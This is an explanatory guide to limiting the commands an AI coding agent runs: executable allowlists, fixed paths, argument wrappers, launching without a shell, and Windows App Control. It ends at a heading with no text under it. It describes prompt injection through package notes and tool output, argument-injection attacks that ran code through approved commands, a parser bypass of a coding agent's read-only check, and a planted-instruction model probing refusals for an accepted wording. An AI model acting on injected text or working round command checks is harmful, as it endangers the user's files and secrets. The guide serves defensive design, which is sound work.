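# Constraining the commands AI agents run: executable allowlists, launching without a shell, timeouts and process-tree termination

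## How an agent's command becomes a running process

An AI agent is a large language model working in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is any operation the software offers to the model, such as a web search or a calendar lookup. The broadest tool runs commands on a computer. An agent can use it to install packages, compile code and run tests, but also to delete photographs, upload a password file or leave forgotten programs running.

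The harness is the ordinary program around the model. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that a practical agent is best understood as a model inside a harness, because the harness determines what the model can reach, how it may act and when the loop must stop. The part of the harness that checks, starts, times and ends commands is the command runner. It may be twenty lines of Python or a large component of a commercial product, and the limits on an agent's commands depend heavily on how well it is built.

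A small example shows most of the difficulties. A developer with a Windows laptop asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a JavaScript project. The agent edits a file and then runs `npm test`, the usual command for running a project's tests. (npm is the package manager that comes with Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser.) The tests need a web server, so the test program starts one on the laptop. The tests pass and the test program ends, but the server keeps running.

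### From tool call to exit code

The model requests a command by producing a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs, but does not run the command itself. In Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the tool call contains the text of one command, such as `npm test`, and the developer's application decides what to do with it. The application can refuse the command or show it to a person before anything runs.

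If the harness goes ahead, the command runner checks the request against its rules and then has the operating system create a process. The runner collects the program's output as it runs. Programs write results to standard output and error messages to standard error. Anthropic's sample code merges the two so that each error message appears at the point in the output where the error occurred.

When a process ends, the operating system keeps a number called the exit code. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *Terminating a Process*, the program may have supplied the number when it finished, another process may have supplied it when forcing the program to end, or it may be the code of the error that crashed the program. The command runner therefore can't determine from the number alone whether a program finished or was cut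 short, so a careful command runner records timeouts separately. OpenAI's *Shell* guide instructs developers to return an explicit timeout outcome along with any output the command had produced by then. It also instructs them to keep the output of failed commands, because the model needs the error text to work out its next step.

The harness then adds the result to the list of messages that the model reads, and the loop repeats. In the example, a command runner that waits only for the process it started would return a list of passed tests and an exit code of zero, but nothing about the server.

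Designers differ on how much should carry over from one command to the next. Anthropic recommends keeping a single bash process alive (bash is the usual command-line program on Linux), so that a change of folder or a new setting still applies to the next command. Docker's *Shell Tool*, the documentation for the command tool in Docker's agent software, instead describes a fresh session for every call. A persistent session suits a model that works in small steps, but a check on one command must also account for the commands before it. An earlier command may have moved the session to a different folder, so that a deletion happens in the wrong place. It may also have changed PATH, the list of folders in which the system looks up program names, so that the same name now runs a different program. Pirch and colleagues count this kind of redirection among the weaknesses of current agents, and they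 propose a set of tools that nothing can re-register or replace while the agent runs.

### Processes, children and what they inherit

A process is a running program, along with everything the operating system has assigned to it. Microsoft's *About Processes and Threads* lists what a process has, including memory, the program's code, open connections to files and other system objects, an identifying number, environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) and a security context. The security context matters most for an agent because it records which user the process acts for, which determines what the process may read, change or delete.

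Any process can start others. Microsoft's *Child Processes* calls the process that creates another the parent and the new process its child. A process and all its descendants make up a process tree. By default, a child runs under the same user account as its parent, and according to Microsoft's *Inheritance*, it can also inherit open files, environment variables and the current folder.

The harness runs under the developer's account, so `npm test` and every program it starts do too. Each of them can open the developer's private documents and saved login keys without having to break in. If the developer keeps a cloud password in an environment variable, as many do, each of them may also receive a copy of it. A parent process can withhold much of what a child would otherwise inherit, but somebody has to write the code that does so.

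Child processes inherit from their parents, but Microsoft states that when Windows terminates a process, it does not terminate that process's children. A child that outlives its parent, like the test server, is called an orphan process.

### Starting a program or handing text to a shell

A command runner can turn the text of a command into a process in two ways. It can start the program directly by naming an executable file and supplying an argument list, the separate strings that the program receives when it starts. For `npm test`, the program is npm and the only argument is `test`. The runner can instead pass the whole line to a shell, a program such as bash or cmd.exe that interprets the text as commands and starts the programs they specify.

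Running a command through a shell and starting the program directly give different results when the line contains a metacharacter, a character that a shell treats as an instruction. In `npm test > report.txt`, for example, a shell uses `>` to write the output to a file. If the command runner starts npm directly, npm receives `>` and `report.txt` as two extra arguments, and no file is created. Other metacharacters chain a second command onto the first, which is convenient when typing commands by hand but makes it harder to check what a line will do.

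Shells also differ in syntax. Docker's tool reports the detected shell to the model because a double ampersand, which joins two commands in bash, is a syntax error in the older version of PowerShell that comes with Windows. If a checker and the shell split a line by different rules, the checker can easily approve a command that the shell interprets differently. Anthropic includes such a checker in its guide but calls it "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary". The checker misses an operator that has no space between it and the neighbouring word, so Anthropic recommends isolating the whole session in a container or virtual machine.

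The products that Anthropic and Docker document take a line of shell text as input. OpenAI's *Local shell*, which the company now marks as outdated, receives the command already split into separate strings. A developer who wants to launch programs directly can still do so by defining a custom tool with one field for the program and another for its arguments.

Even then the example has a surprise in it. `npm test` is only a label. The actual command stands in a file called package.json inside the project, under an entry named "test", as the documentation of npm explains, and npm passes that entry to a shell of its own, which on Windows is cmd.exe unless the user configures another. So a command runner that scrupulously avoids shells gets one anyway, a level further down:

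```
command runner
└── npm (running in Node.js)
    └── cmd.exe
        └── Node.js, running the test program
            └── Node.js, running the local server
```

There may be another cmd.exe at the top, depending on how the command runner starts npm. Node.js appears three times. Like Python and PowerShell, it is an interpreter, a program that executes code given to it as text. An agent that is allowed to run an interpreter can run whatever code the interpreter receives, and here that code comes from project files the agent has just been editing. Docker's software sorts commands into safe, destructive and unknown before anyone approves them, and it puts ordinary tests and builds in the unknown group. That seems right, because nobody can tell from the words `npm test` what will happen.

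### Three causes of harm

The simplest cause is a mistaken command. The model deletes a folder it wrongly identified as temporary, or runs the right command in the wrong place. Many mistakes do no harm. For example, a command in the wrong shell's syntax usually fails with an error, and the model tries again. The serious mistakes are hard to undo. Docker's list of destructive commands includes recursive deletion, formatting a disk and removing a storage volume, and the software gives each match an estimate of how far the damage could spread.

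The second cause is prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that a model treats as an instruction. For example, the notes in a package downloaded into the project might tell AI agents to run a certain script before testing. The model receives those notes in the same stream of text as the developer's request and may follow them. Pirch and colleagues found that all four widely used agents they examined put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context. OpenAI warns developers that anything fetched over the network may carry hidden instructions. The output of `npm test` could also carry such instructions, because the harness gives it to the model.

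The command runner receives the same string whether the model requested a deletion by mistake or an attacker planted it, and nothing in the string shows which happened. Its checks therefore have to be based on what the command could do. A check that catches most mistakes may still be poor protection against injection, because attackers search for gaps in the rules that a mistake would hit only by chance.

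The third cause is a command that never ends, even though nothing may be wrong with the command itself. Some programs wait for a person to type something. Docker's example is sudo, the Linux command for acting as administrator, which by default hangs at its password prompt until the time limit expires because no one is there to answer. In Anthropic's persistent session, a waiting command blocks every command after it, because the sample code detects the end of a command by a marker line that never arrives. Other programs, including servers, run until someone stops them. The test server is a variant that is easier to overlook, because the command the agent asked for ended promptly with a successful exit code while one of its descendants kept running. That leftover process still has the developer's permissions, uses memory and occupies its network port, so the next `npm test` may fail for reasons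 unrelated to the code.

### Why an instruction to the model is not a limit

A developer can usefully tell the model, in its standing instructions, never to delete files outside the project and always to stop the servers it starts. Docker's notes on shell syntax are instructions of this kind, meant to reduce failed attempts.

But such an instruction is more text in the model's input. It makes some outputs more likely, but no component checks the next command against it before the command runs. Pirch and colleagues argue that security guidance in the instruction files of the agents they studied works only through the model, so text that the model reads later can override it. They conclude that a designer should treat the model the way an operating system treats a user, as someone who may be deceived at any time and whose requests must pass checks that work even then. They tested general-purpose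 assistants in the style of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and deliberately left out coding agents as more tightly controlled, so their failure results do not directly apply to the agent on the laptop. Their argument about instructions still applies, because it depends only on how a language model takes in text.

Zhou and colleagues describe moving rules out of the prompt and into settings that the harness enforces while the agent runs, including caps on steps, cost and time. In OpenAI's older tool, for example, the model could propose a time limit with each command, but OpenAI told developers to treat the number as "only a hint" and impose their own.

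Enforcement in the harness has a weakness too. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. A command runner under the developer's own account has a similar problem, since a program it starts may have permission to edit the runner's settings file. The operating system therefore has to enforce some limits that the agent's account cannot change.

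Five controls govern different aspects of each command. An allowlist specifies which programs may start and with which arguments, and anything else is refused or sent to a person. The launch method determines whether the program receives its arguments as plain strings or a shell interprets them first. A wall-clock timeout limits the command's total elapsed time, which must include time spent waiting. Process-tree control determines which other processes end with the command. On Windows, this is usually done with a job object, which groups processes so that, as Microsoft documents, one operation affects them all. An operating-system sandbox restricts which files and network connections the command and its descendants may access for as long as they run. For `npm test`, the allowlist can approve npm without checking the contents of package.json, and a timeout on npm does not stop a server that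 keeps running after npm exits.

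## Choosing the executables and arguments to allow

A command runner can start a requested command such as `git log` or `npm test`, refuse it or show it to a person. To choose, it needs a list of allowed programs, a way to tell which file each program name refers to, and rules about arguments. The argument rules take most of the work because the same program can be harmless with some arguments and destructive with others.

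### Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist lets only the named commands run without a person's approval, while a denylist blocks the named commands and lets everything else run. In the *Guide to Application Whitelisting* from the US standards agency NIST, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) treat antivirus software as a denylist because it blocks what its makers already know to be bad. They expect an allowlist to do much better against malicious programs that nobody has seen before.

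The command tool in Pydantic's Python toolkit for agents accepts an allowlist or a denylist, but not both, according to its documentation, *Shell*. By default, the tool uses a denylist of ten destructive programs, including `rm`, which deletes files on Linux, and `shutdown`. Blocking `rm` stops a model from mistakenly using the usual deletion command. But Python and git can delete files too, and nobody can name every program that can. *Shell execution*, a chapter in the manual for the Rust toolkit agentkit, recommends preferring an allowlist because safe commands are easier to list than dangerous ones.

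Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to notice than omissions from a denylist. If an allowlist lacks a program the agent needs, the agent's work stops and somebody notices within minutes, whereas nobody notices a dangerous program missing from a denylist until it runs.

Pydantic's tool ignores an empty allowlist and falls back on its denylist, so a developer who passes an empty list expecting to block every command will instead allow nearly all of them. A safer runner refuses every command when its allowlist is empty or when it cannot read its rules.

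Most runners also need a rule for commands that appear on no list. Sedgewick and colleagues call these a graylist and suggest asking the user or an administrator. In agentkit's sample policy, the runner allows four programs by name, refuses three and asks a person about the rest. A short denylist still has one good use alongside approval, which is to stop a hurried person from approving a command that should never run, such as one that formats a disk. The runner must check the denylist first, so that neither an allow rule nor a person's approval can override it.

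### Building the list from logged commands

A developer can rarely name in advance every command an agent will need, so the practical first step is to record the commands it requests. Application-control products can do this in audit mode, which lets every program run and logs the ones that the rules would have blocked. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend using this mode before enforcing the rules. Letting an agent run any command is risky, so the trial should take place in a disposable virtual machine or with a person approving each command.

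For each request, the log should record the full path of the program that actually started, each argument as a separate item, the working folder, the time, the decision and the exit code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, advises organisations to log allowed runs as well as blocked ones, since both can help expose an attack. agentkit passes the names of environment variables to its permission check but not their values, on the reasoning that a name such as `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` is enough to raise an alarm. Logging only the names also keeps passwords stored in those variables out of the log.

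After a week or so, the developer sorts the log by program and subcommand (the word after the program's name, such as `log` in `git log`) and decides about each group. For the JavaScript project in the example, the result might look like this:

| Logged command | Effect on the laptop | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `git status`, `git log`, `git diff` | Reads the project's state and history | Allow, with fixed options |
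| `rg` and a search text | Searches files for the text | Allow, through a wrapper |
| `git commit` | Adds to the history and may run the project's own scripts | Ask a person |
| `git push` | Sends the history to a server | Ask a person |
| `npm install` and a package name | Downloads code and may run it | Ask a person |
| `npm test` | Runs whatever the project defines as its tests | Allow only in a sandbox |

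The developer can learn from such a log which commands the agent needs, but still has to judge whether they are safe, since a frequently used command may be no safer than a rare one. Sedgewick and colleagues insist on a clean machine for recording approved software, because malware already on the machine would end up on the list. Similarly, hostile text that the agent reads during the trial could lead it to run harmful commands that end up in the log, so the trial should use repositories that the developer trusts.

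The developer then switches the runner to enforcement and reviews the commands it refuses. If the agent needed one of them, the developer should add a rule that allows only that command. If the developer keeps allowing whole programs instead, as is tempting, the allowlist will permit almost everything again after a few months.

### Which file a name stands for

An allowlist entry such as `git` doesn't specify which file to run. The operating system runs the first match it finds in its search folders, most of which come from PATH. If the developer's account can write to a folder early in PATH, any program the agent runs can add a different file named `git` there, and the system may then run that file instead.

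Windows looks for a command in the current folder before any folder in PATH. The Go Blog traced this order in 2021 to the default of a Unix shell from 1979. MS-DOS adopted the order and Windows kept it. Developers usually start a coding agent inside the project's folder, which makes it the current folder. If a downloaded repository contains a file named git.exe, a request for `git` can then start that file. The documentation for safeexec, *A Go module that provides a stabler alternative to exec.LookPath()*, describes this fault in version 1.18 and older of the Go programming language.

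eryksun (2020), a contributor to Python's issue tracker, pointed out that when Python starts a program on Windows without a shell, the working folder and PATH set for the new process don't affect where Windows looks for the program. On Linux and macOS, either setting can change where the system looks. A developer who tests a runner on a Mac may therefore wrongly conclude that a clean PATH also protects it on Windows.

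Software makers have closed some of these gaps. Since version 3.12, Python no longer searches the current folder and PATH for cmd.exe. Windows also checks whether to include the current folder in its search, as Microsoft's *NeedCurrentDirectoryForExePathA function (processenv.h)* describes, and setting the environment variable `NoDefaultCurrentDirectoryInExePath` excludes that folder. A runner that relies on these fixes is safe only with the right versions and settings.

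A fixed full path avoids the search. When setting up the runner, the developer writes a table that pairs each permitted name with one file, for example `git` with `C:\Program Files\Git\cmd\git.exe`. The model's request still contains only the name `git`, which the runner looks up before passing the full path to the operating system. A request that contains a path, such as `.\git`, matches nothing in the table, so the runner rejects it.

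Allowing an executable by its full path helps only if the agent can't replace the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts path rules only if file permissions prevent unauthorised changes to the folder and its contents, and it rejects rules based on file name alone. On a standard Windows installation, only administrators can write to Program Files, but an ordinary account can usually write to a new folder directly under `C:\`. Many development tools install in the user's profile, where any command the agent runs can overwrite them.

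For such tools, the runner can examine the file itself, using a cryptographic hash or a digital signature. A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. A digital signature is a publisher's cryptographic mark showing who released the file and that nobody has altered it since.

| The runner checks | It accepts | The rule needs a change when | Main weakness |
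|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name | The first file the search finds under that name | The name changes | A file in the project can take the name |
| Full path | Whatever file stands at that location | The program moves | Anyone who can write there can replace the file |
| Hash | One exact version of one file | Every update | Old versions with known faults stay approved until someone removes them |
| Signature | Any file the publisher has signed | The publisher changes its certificate | It also admits the publisher's other programs and older versions |

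Sedgewick and colleagues favour combining a signature with a hash, but concede that the upkeep can be a heavy burden. For a command runner, allowing executables by their full path in an administrator-only folder seems better. The rule still works after updates, and it leaves no gap between checking the file and starting it. With a hash, another process may replace the file in that gap unless the runner also prevents writing to it.

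### Why a program name is too coarse

Even if the runner always starts the right git, an allowlist entry that names only the program permits everything git can do. That includes showing a project's history, but also rewriting that history, deleting untracked files and sending the whole project to a server.

The problem is less obvious with other programs. Many search tools have an option that runs another program on each result, and many tools that normally print text have an option that writes it to a file. If the agent can choose the options, it can use an approved search tool to start programs that aren't on the list. Pydantic's tool checks only the first word of a command, and its documentation names git, make and uv (a Python package manager) among programs that can start arbitrary processes. The documentation calls the allowlist "a guardrail against accidents, not a security boundary".

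Argument injection means supplying a value that the receiving program reads as an option instead of as data. The model may believe it is passing along a search term or a file name, perhaps one that it found in a web page. In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it ran unauthorised code through three popular agents by injecting arguments into commands that those agents had approved in advance. (RCE stands for remote code execution, running one's own code on someone else's machine.)

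Trail of Bits considers it futile to search each command for dangerous options and refuse those, because a filter has to account for all of the hundreds of options that common utilities have between them. Parsing errors can also defeat a filter. In an advisory that GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) reproduces, Anthropic reports that errors in parsing shell commands and short options made it possible to bypass the read-only check in Claude Code, its coding agent, and run arbitrary code. An update has since fixed this.

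Even a careful list of subcommands can admit too much. *Shell Tool*, by a developer who publishes as theagenticguy, documents the command tool of a code-analysis agent. The tool treats nineteen git subcommands as read-only, among them `branch`, `tag`, `remote`, `stash` and `reflog`. These five can display information, but with other arguments they can also change or delete things. The tool accepts `git config` only with options that read settings, and the same kind of restriction would have worked for these five. The documentation describes the validation layer as the security boundary, but Pydantic's description would fit this tool better, because the list also admits Python, Node.js and make, and the tool passes every approved line to a shell.

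### Building the argument list inside the runner

A sounder approach is to have the runner write the options and let the model supply only a few values. The developer first chooses which subcommands to permit or, if the program has none, the one job it may do. This blocks everything else the program can do, without anyone having to list it.

Next, the runner checks each value against its assigned type. A result count must be a whole number between 1 and 200, and a mode must be one of a few fixed words. A file must be given as a relative path, which the runner converts to a full path, following any links, to confirm that it is inside the project. The runner must compare the paths folder by folder. A plain text comparison would accept `C:\work\shop-backup` as part of `C:\work\shop` because the first string begins with the second.

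These choices then go into a wrapper, a small function that the model can call as a separate tool. In agentkit's general-purpose tool, the model fills in the program, its arguments, the working folder and the environment variables. Separating the program from its arguments is useful, but the model still controls all four fields, and both the folder and the variables can change what a program does. A wrapper named `search_text` might have only two fields, one for the text and one for the folder. The model cannot set options because the wrapper has no field for them.

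One danger remains. A developer asks the agent where the project mentions `--verbose`, and the agent passes that text to the search tool. Most search programs would read it as an option. The usual remedy is the separator `--`, two hyphens standing alone, which by a widespread convention marks the end of the options. For ripgrep, a fast search program whose command is `rg`, the wrapper would build this argument list:

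```
--no-config  --fixed-strings  --max-count  50  --  --verbose  src
```

The runner wrote everything up to the separator. `--no-config` makes ripgrep ignore a settings file that could add options, and `--fixed-strings` makes it search for the exact text. After the separator, ripgrep treats `--verbose` as the text to find and `src` as the folder to search.

The type checks have to be sufficient without the separator, because its protection is limited. It works only in programs that follow the convention, so a developer has to test it with each one. It protects only the arguments after it, and some values have to come before it. In git, `--` separates commits from file paths, so a commit name goes before it, where git would still read a leading hyphen as the start of an option. (Newer versions of git have another marker, `--end-of-options`, for that position.) npm uses `--` to pass whatever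 follows to the project's own script, which may well interpret it as options. The separator also doesn't block a path that points to the developer's private keys.

Trail of Bits ranks a sandbox as its strongest recommendation and calls allowlists of safe commands without one "fundamentally flawed". If a sandbox is not possible, it recommends a wrapper for each tool that puts the separator before any outside value and does not use a shell. For developers who use neither, it recommends drastically cutting the list of approved programs and regularly comparing it with public catalogues of programs that attackers misuse. It also advises logging every command and bringing a person back in when a chain of tool calls looks suspicious.

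That last recommendation also applies to refusals. When Pydantic's tool refuses a command, it reports the refusal to the model so that the model can try a permitted one. This is sensible after a mistake, but a model following planted instructions can use the same replies to search for a wording of the command that the tool accepts. A runner could stop after several refusals in a row and show the whole sequence to a person.

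### A complete rule for read-only git

The following rule lets an agent inspect a project's history and its uncommitted changes. A commit is one saved state of the project, and `HEAD` is git's name for the current one. In the last part of the rule, words in capitals other than `HEAD` stand for values the runner has checked.

```
tool            git_read
program         C:\Program Files\Git\cmd\git.exe
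folder          top folder of the project; the model cannot change it
environment     a fresh set from the runner, plus GIT_NO_LAZY_FETCH=1

fields the model can fill in
  action        status, log, show or diff
  commit        HEAD, or 7 to 64 characters from 0-9 and a-f
                (default: HEAD)
  count         whole number from 1 to 200 (default: 20)
  path          relative path inside the project (optional)

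arguments before every action
  --no-pager  --no-optional-locks  --literal-pathspecs
  -c  core.fsmonitor=false
  -c  core.hooksPath=C:\Program Files\runner\no-hooks
  -c  log.showSignature=false

arguments for each action
  status        status --short --ignore-submodules=all -- PATH
  log           log --oneline -n COUNT COMMIT -- PATH
  show          show --format=medium --no-ext-diff --no-textconv
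                --ignore-submodules=all COMMIT -- PATH
  diff          diff --no-ext-diff --no-textconv
                --ignore-submodules=all COMMIT -- PATH

anything else   refuse, log, and tell the model what the tool accepts
```

If the model requests the last five commits that touched `src/cart.js`, the runner adds `log`, `--oneline`, `-n`, `5`, `HEAD`, `--` and `src/cart.js` after the fixed arguments, each as a separate string. If the model puts anything with a hyphen into the commit field, the value fails the type check and the runner doesn't start git. The model also can't name a branch, which is slightly inconvenient, but the developer can add a field for choosing one of the project's existing branches.

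Most of the fixed arguments stop git from starting other programs, which it can do even when it only reads. Its fsmonitor feature can run a helper program to find changed files, and it played a part in an attack on Claude Code that GitLab lists. Git also runs scripts called hooks at certain moments, so the rule points it to an empty hooks folder that only an administrator can change. Other switches keep git from starting a program to page through the output, check signatures or convert and compare files. `--no-optional-locks` prevents `status` from updating git's index, its record of the project's files, as a side effect. `--literal-pathspecs` makes git treat paths as plain text, because some characters in them otherwise have a special meaning, even after the separator. `GIT_NO_LAZY_FETCH` stops newer versions of git from downloading missing parts of the history.

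The fresh environment also matters because git takes some settings from environment variables. The tool that theagenticguy documents accepts a variable assignment before a git command, so the model can influence git through more than the arguments that the tool checks.

A repository's configuration can still name filter programs that git runs on a file before comparing it with the stored version, and no single option turns them all off. The agent must therefore not be able to change the configuration in the project's `.git` folder. The harness can refuse such changes in its own file-editing tool, but a test program running under the developer's account could still make them, so the operating system has to protect the folder. Until it does, a cautious developer can allow only `git log` and `git show`, which read stored versions and don't need the filters.

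Read-only commands can still do harm. For example, `git show` can display a password that someone accidentally committed years ago, which puts the password in the model's input.

### Build and test tools run the project's own code

A rule this strict is possible for git because git's developers decided what `log` does, but what `npm test` runs depends on the project. Even if the runner fixes the full path of npm, permits only the subcommand `test` and refuses every further argument, the agent can still run any code by editing a test file and then running the tests.

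Other build and test tools work the same way. `make` runs the commands in a project's Makefile, and Cargo, the build tool for Rust, compiles and runs a build script if the project has one. agentkit's sample policy allows Cargo by name, alongside programs that only list or display files. Installing a package can also run code, because many packages come with installation scripts. npm's `--ignore-scripts` option skips them, but some packages don't work without them.

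A developer can reduce this risk somewhat by having the runner store a hash of package.json and ask a person whenever the file has changed since the last approval. That catches a replaced test command, but it doesn't cover the test files or the program under test, which the agent has to edit to do its job. Asking about every change to those files would make the agent nearly useless. It is more realistic to treat permission to run the tests as permission to run code, and to decide how much damage code with those permissions could do.

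An allowlist inside the runner covers only the first process, the one the runner starts itself. When npm then starts cmd.exe, and cmd.exe starts Node.js, each program calls the operating system directly, and the runner doesn't check those calls. If a test script downloads and starts an unknown program, the allowlist won't block it, however short the list is.

### An allowlist that Windows applies to every process

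Windows has its own allowlist, App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control. Microsoft states that App Control policies apply to the whole computer and all its users. Windows therefore checks a program against the policy whether the command runner, npm or a test script starts it.

Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* describes how a policy identifies programs. An administrator can approve a single file by its hash, everything from one publisher, or one named file from one publisher at or above a given version. The minimum version keeps out old versions with known faults, which plain signature rules would allow. An administrator can also approve files by path, but by default Windows applies path rules only to locations that only administrators can write to. Deny rules take precedence over allow rules. By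 default, a new policy covers only code that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, until the administrator switches on the option for ordinary programs.

In Microsoft's example, an administrator wants a group of servers to run only software from known suppliers, plus one unsigned program that the organisation wrote. The administrator installs everything on a reference server and has Windows generate a policy that approves signed software by publisher and the unsigned program by hash. The policy runs first in audit mode and then in enforcement mode. Updates from the same suppliers don't require a policy change, but each new version of the in-house program does.

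The programs built on a developer's laptop are much more like that in-house program than the suppliers' software. Every time a developer compiles a program in a language such as Rust or C++, they get a new file with a new hash and usually no signature. A path rule for the project folder would fail the default check, because the developer's account needs write access to it. The administrator can turn that check off, but then anything the agent downloads into the folder can run too. Attackers can also use PowerShell and MSBuild, Microsoft's build tool, to get around the policy. Microsoft recommends blocking them unless they are absolutely necessary, but a team that builds its software with MSBuild has to allow it.

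An allowlist needs continual maintenance. Microsoft's *Plan for App Control for Business lifecycle policy management* describes a cycle in which administrators draft a policy, deploy it in audit mode, study the events and correct the rules before enforcing it. They repeat the cycle whenever the set of trusted software changes. An organisation can reduce this work by distributing all its software through a single trusted installer, but it still needs people to help users whose programs no longer start. Sedgewick and colleagues expect this kind of control to require dedicated staff, and they consider it generally impractical on individually managed computers. The block events are useful to administrators because each one records both the blocked file and the process that tried to start it. They can show, for example, that npm's child process, and not the developer, tried to run something new.

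App Control also can't hold the agent to a stricter list than the developer, because its policy applies to all users. AppLocker, an older Windows feature, can apply different rules to different accounts, which would suit an agent with its own account. But Microsoft does not consider AppLocker a security feature and no longer adds functions to its management interface. It suggests using App Control to enforce the strictest rules that all users can work under, with AppLocker as a supplement. For Linux, the Australian Cyber Security Centre points to fapolicyd, a service that allows or blocks programs based on their path, hash or file type, or on whether the system's package manager installed them.

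The attributes that Microsoft lists for App Control rules don't include a program's arguments. `git log` and `git push` run the same approved file, so the command runner still has to enforce the rule for read-only git. On the laptop in the example, `npm test` would run as before, because a workable policy has to approve cmd.exe and Node.js. Windows would block an unapproved program that the tests downloaded and tried to start, but App Control would not stop the tests from deleting the developer's photographs with a few lines of JavaScript, because Node.js is approved and the deletion starts no new program.

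## Starting a program without a shell

The rule for read-only git works only if git receives exactly the arguments the runner wrote. A shell between the runner and git can change those arguments, because it interprets the whole line before it starts any program.

Suppose a project on a Linux machine contains a file named `notes;date`. Linux, macOS and Windows all allow semicolons in file names. The agent tries to read the file with `cat`, which prints a file's contents. If the runner passes the line `cat notes;date` to bash, bash treats the semicolon as the end of a command and the rest of the file name as a second command. It runs `cat notes`, which fails because no file has that name, and then runs `date`, which prints the current date.

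If the runner instead starts `cat` directly, with the single argument `notes;date`, no shell interprets the semicolon as a command separator. `cat` finds the file with that name and prints it.

Printing the date does no harm, but whoever named the file could have put a different program after the semicolon. Quotation marks around the name would have stopped bash from splitting it, but then the runner has to quote every value correctly for the shell that will parse it. In cmd.exe, for instance, an ampersand separates commands, and it is also legal in file names. Values passed as an argument list need no shell quoting because no shell parses them.

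### The setting in Python and Node.js

Python's *subprocess* documentation describes the standard module for starting programs. The module's `shell` option is False by default, so Python starts the program directly. Node.js's *Child process* documentation describes a separate function for each method. `exec` runs the command in a shell, while `execFile` starts the program directly unless the developer turns a shell on.

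| | Through a shell | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `run("cat notes;date", shell=True)` | `run(["cat", "notes;date"])` |
| Node.js | `exec("cat notes;date")` | `execFile("cat", ["notes;date"])` |

A list gives no protection if the shell option is on. On Linux, Python then takes the first item as the command and passes the others to the shell as the shell's own arguments, so `cat` would start without a file name and wait for input. Node.js joins the items into one line without escaping them, so the semicolon separates commands again. Node.js deprecated combining a list with the shell option in versions 22.15 and 23.11, but it still works.

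A few older functions, including Python's `getoutput` and `getstatusoutput`, always use a shell, so a developer reviewing a command runner should search for those as well as for `shell=True`.

Starting programs directly also makes errors clearer. If the program doesn't exist, Python raises an exception. With `shell=True`, the shell starts successfully, and the runner has to work out from the exit code or output that the shell couldn't find the program. The process ID that Python returns in this case is the shell's, which matters when the runner has to end the command.

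Argument injection still works without a shell, because `cat` decides for itself whether a string is an option.

### Replacing what the shell did

Without a shell, the agent loses several conveniences that language models use constantly in their commands. The runner can supply each of them in its own code:

| Shell feature | What the runner does instead |
|---|---|
| Pipe from one program to another | Starts both programs and connects the output of one to the input of the other |
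| Redirection to a file | Checks the path, opens the file and gives it to the program as its standard output |
| Wildcard such as `*.js` | Finds the matching files and passes each name as a separate argument |
| Double ampersand between commands | Runs one command, checks its exit code, then runs the other |
| Variables, and `~` for the home folder | Fills in the value before building the argument list |
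| `cd` | Sets the working folder of the new process |
| `dir`, `copy` and other commands inside cmd.exe | Lists or copies the files with functions of its own language |

A pipe takes the most code. The Python code below searches a project's history for the word "cart". `GIT` and `RG` stand for the full paths of git and ripgrep, and the code leaves out the fixed options from the allowlist rules.

```
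log  = Popen([GIT, "log", "--oneline"], stdout=PIPE)
find = Popen([RG, "--fixed-strings", "--", "cart"],
             stdin=log.stdout, stdout=PIPE)
log.stdout.close()
output = find.communicate()[0]
```

The third statement closes the runner's own copy of the connection, so that if ripgrep ends early, git gets an error when it tries to write and can stop. The search works without this statement. The last statement reads ripgrep's output to the end. A runner must keep reading because a pipe holds a limited amount, and according to the Node.js documentation, a program that fills it waits until something empties it.

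These replacements let the runner check more than it could in a line of shell text. For the pipe, it can check git and ripgrep against the allowlist separately. For `npm test > report.txt`, it can refuse a report file outside the project. Python's documentation permits using the shell's own pipes for trusted input, but a line written by a model that has been reading web pages isn't trusted.

A file that matches a wildcard may have a name that starts with a hyphen, so the runner should put the matching names after the `--` separator or write each as a path beginning with `./`. On Windows, cmd.exe leaves wildcard expansion to the programs, and some of them expand an asterisk even when the runner starts them directly.

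Many runners can skip most of this. If the harness already has tools for listing, searching and writing files, the runner can reject pipes and redirection and have the model use those tools instead. The model will need a few extra tool calls.

### Windows passes one string

On Linux and macOS, the operating system passes arguments to the new program as separate strings. On Windows, the function for starting a program, CreateProcess, takes a single string called the command line, and the new program splits that string into arguments itself.

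Python therefore converts the list into a string, following the rules that Microsoft's C runtime uses to split it again. The C runtime is a library of basic functions that many Windows programs share. Spaces and tabs separate arguments, and double quotation marks hold together an argument that contains spaces. A backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark an ordinary character. Two backslashes before a quotation mark stand for one backslash, and backslashes anywhere else are ordinary characters.

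These rules produce an odd result for a folder path that ends in a backslash:

```
arguments        two words    C:\my project\
command line     "two words" "C:\my project\\"
```

When Python quotes a path that ends in a backslash, it doubles that backslash. If a developer builds the string by hand and doesn't double it, the program reads the closing quotation mark as part of the path and may merge the next argument into it. This is a good reason to pass the library a list even on Windows, where a hand-built string usually appears to work.

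The conversion is reliable only if the program splits the string by the same rules. Most programs do, but they don't have to. Node.js's `windowsVerbatimArguments` option turns off its quoting so that a developer can write the string for a program that uses different rules. Before adding a program to the allowlist on Windows, a developer should test it with an argument containing a space, another containing a quotation mark, and a path ending in a backslash.

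### Batch files and the fixes of 2024

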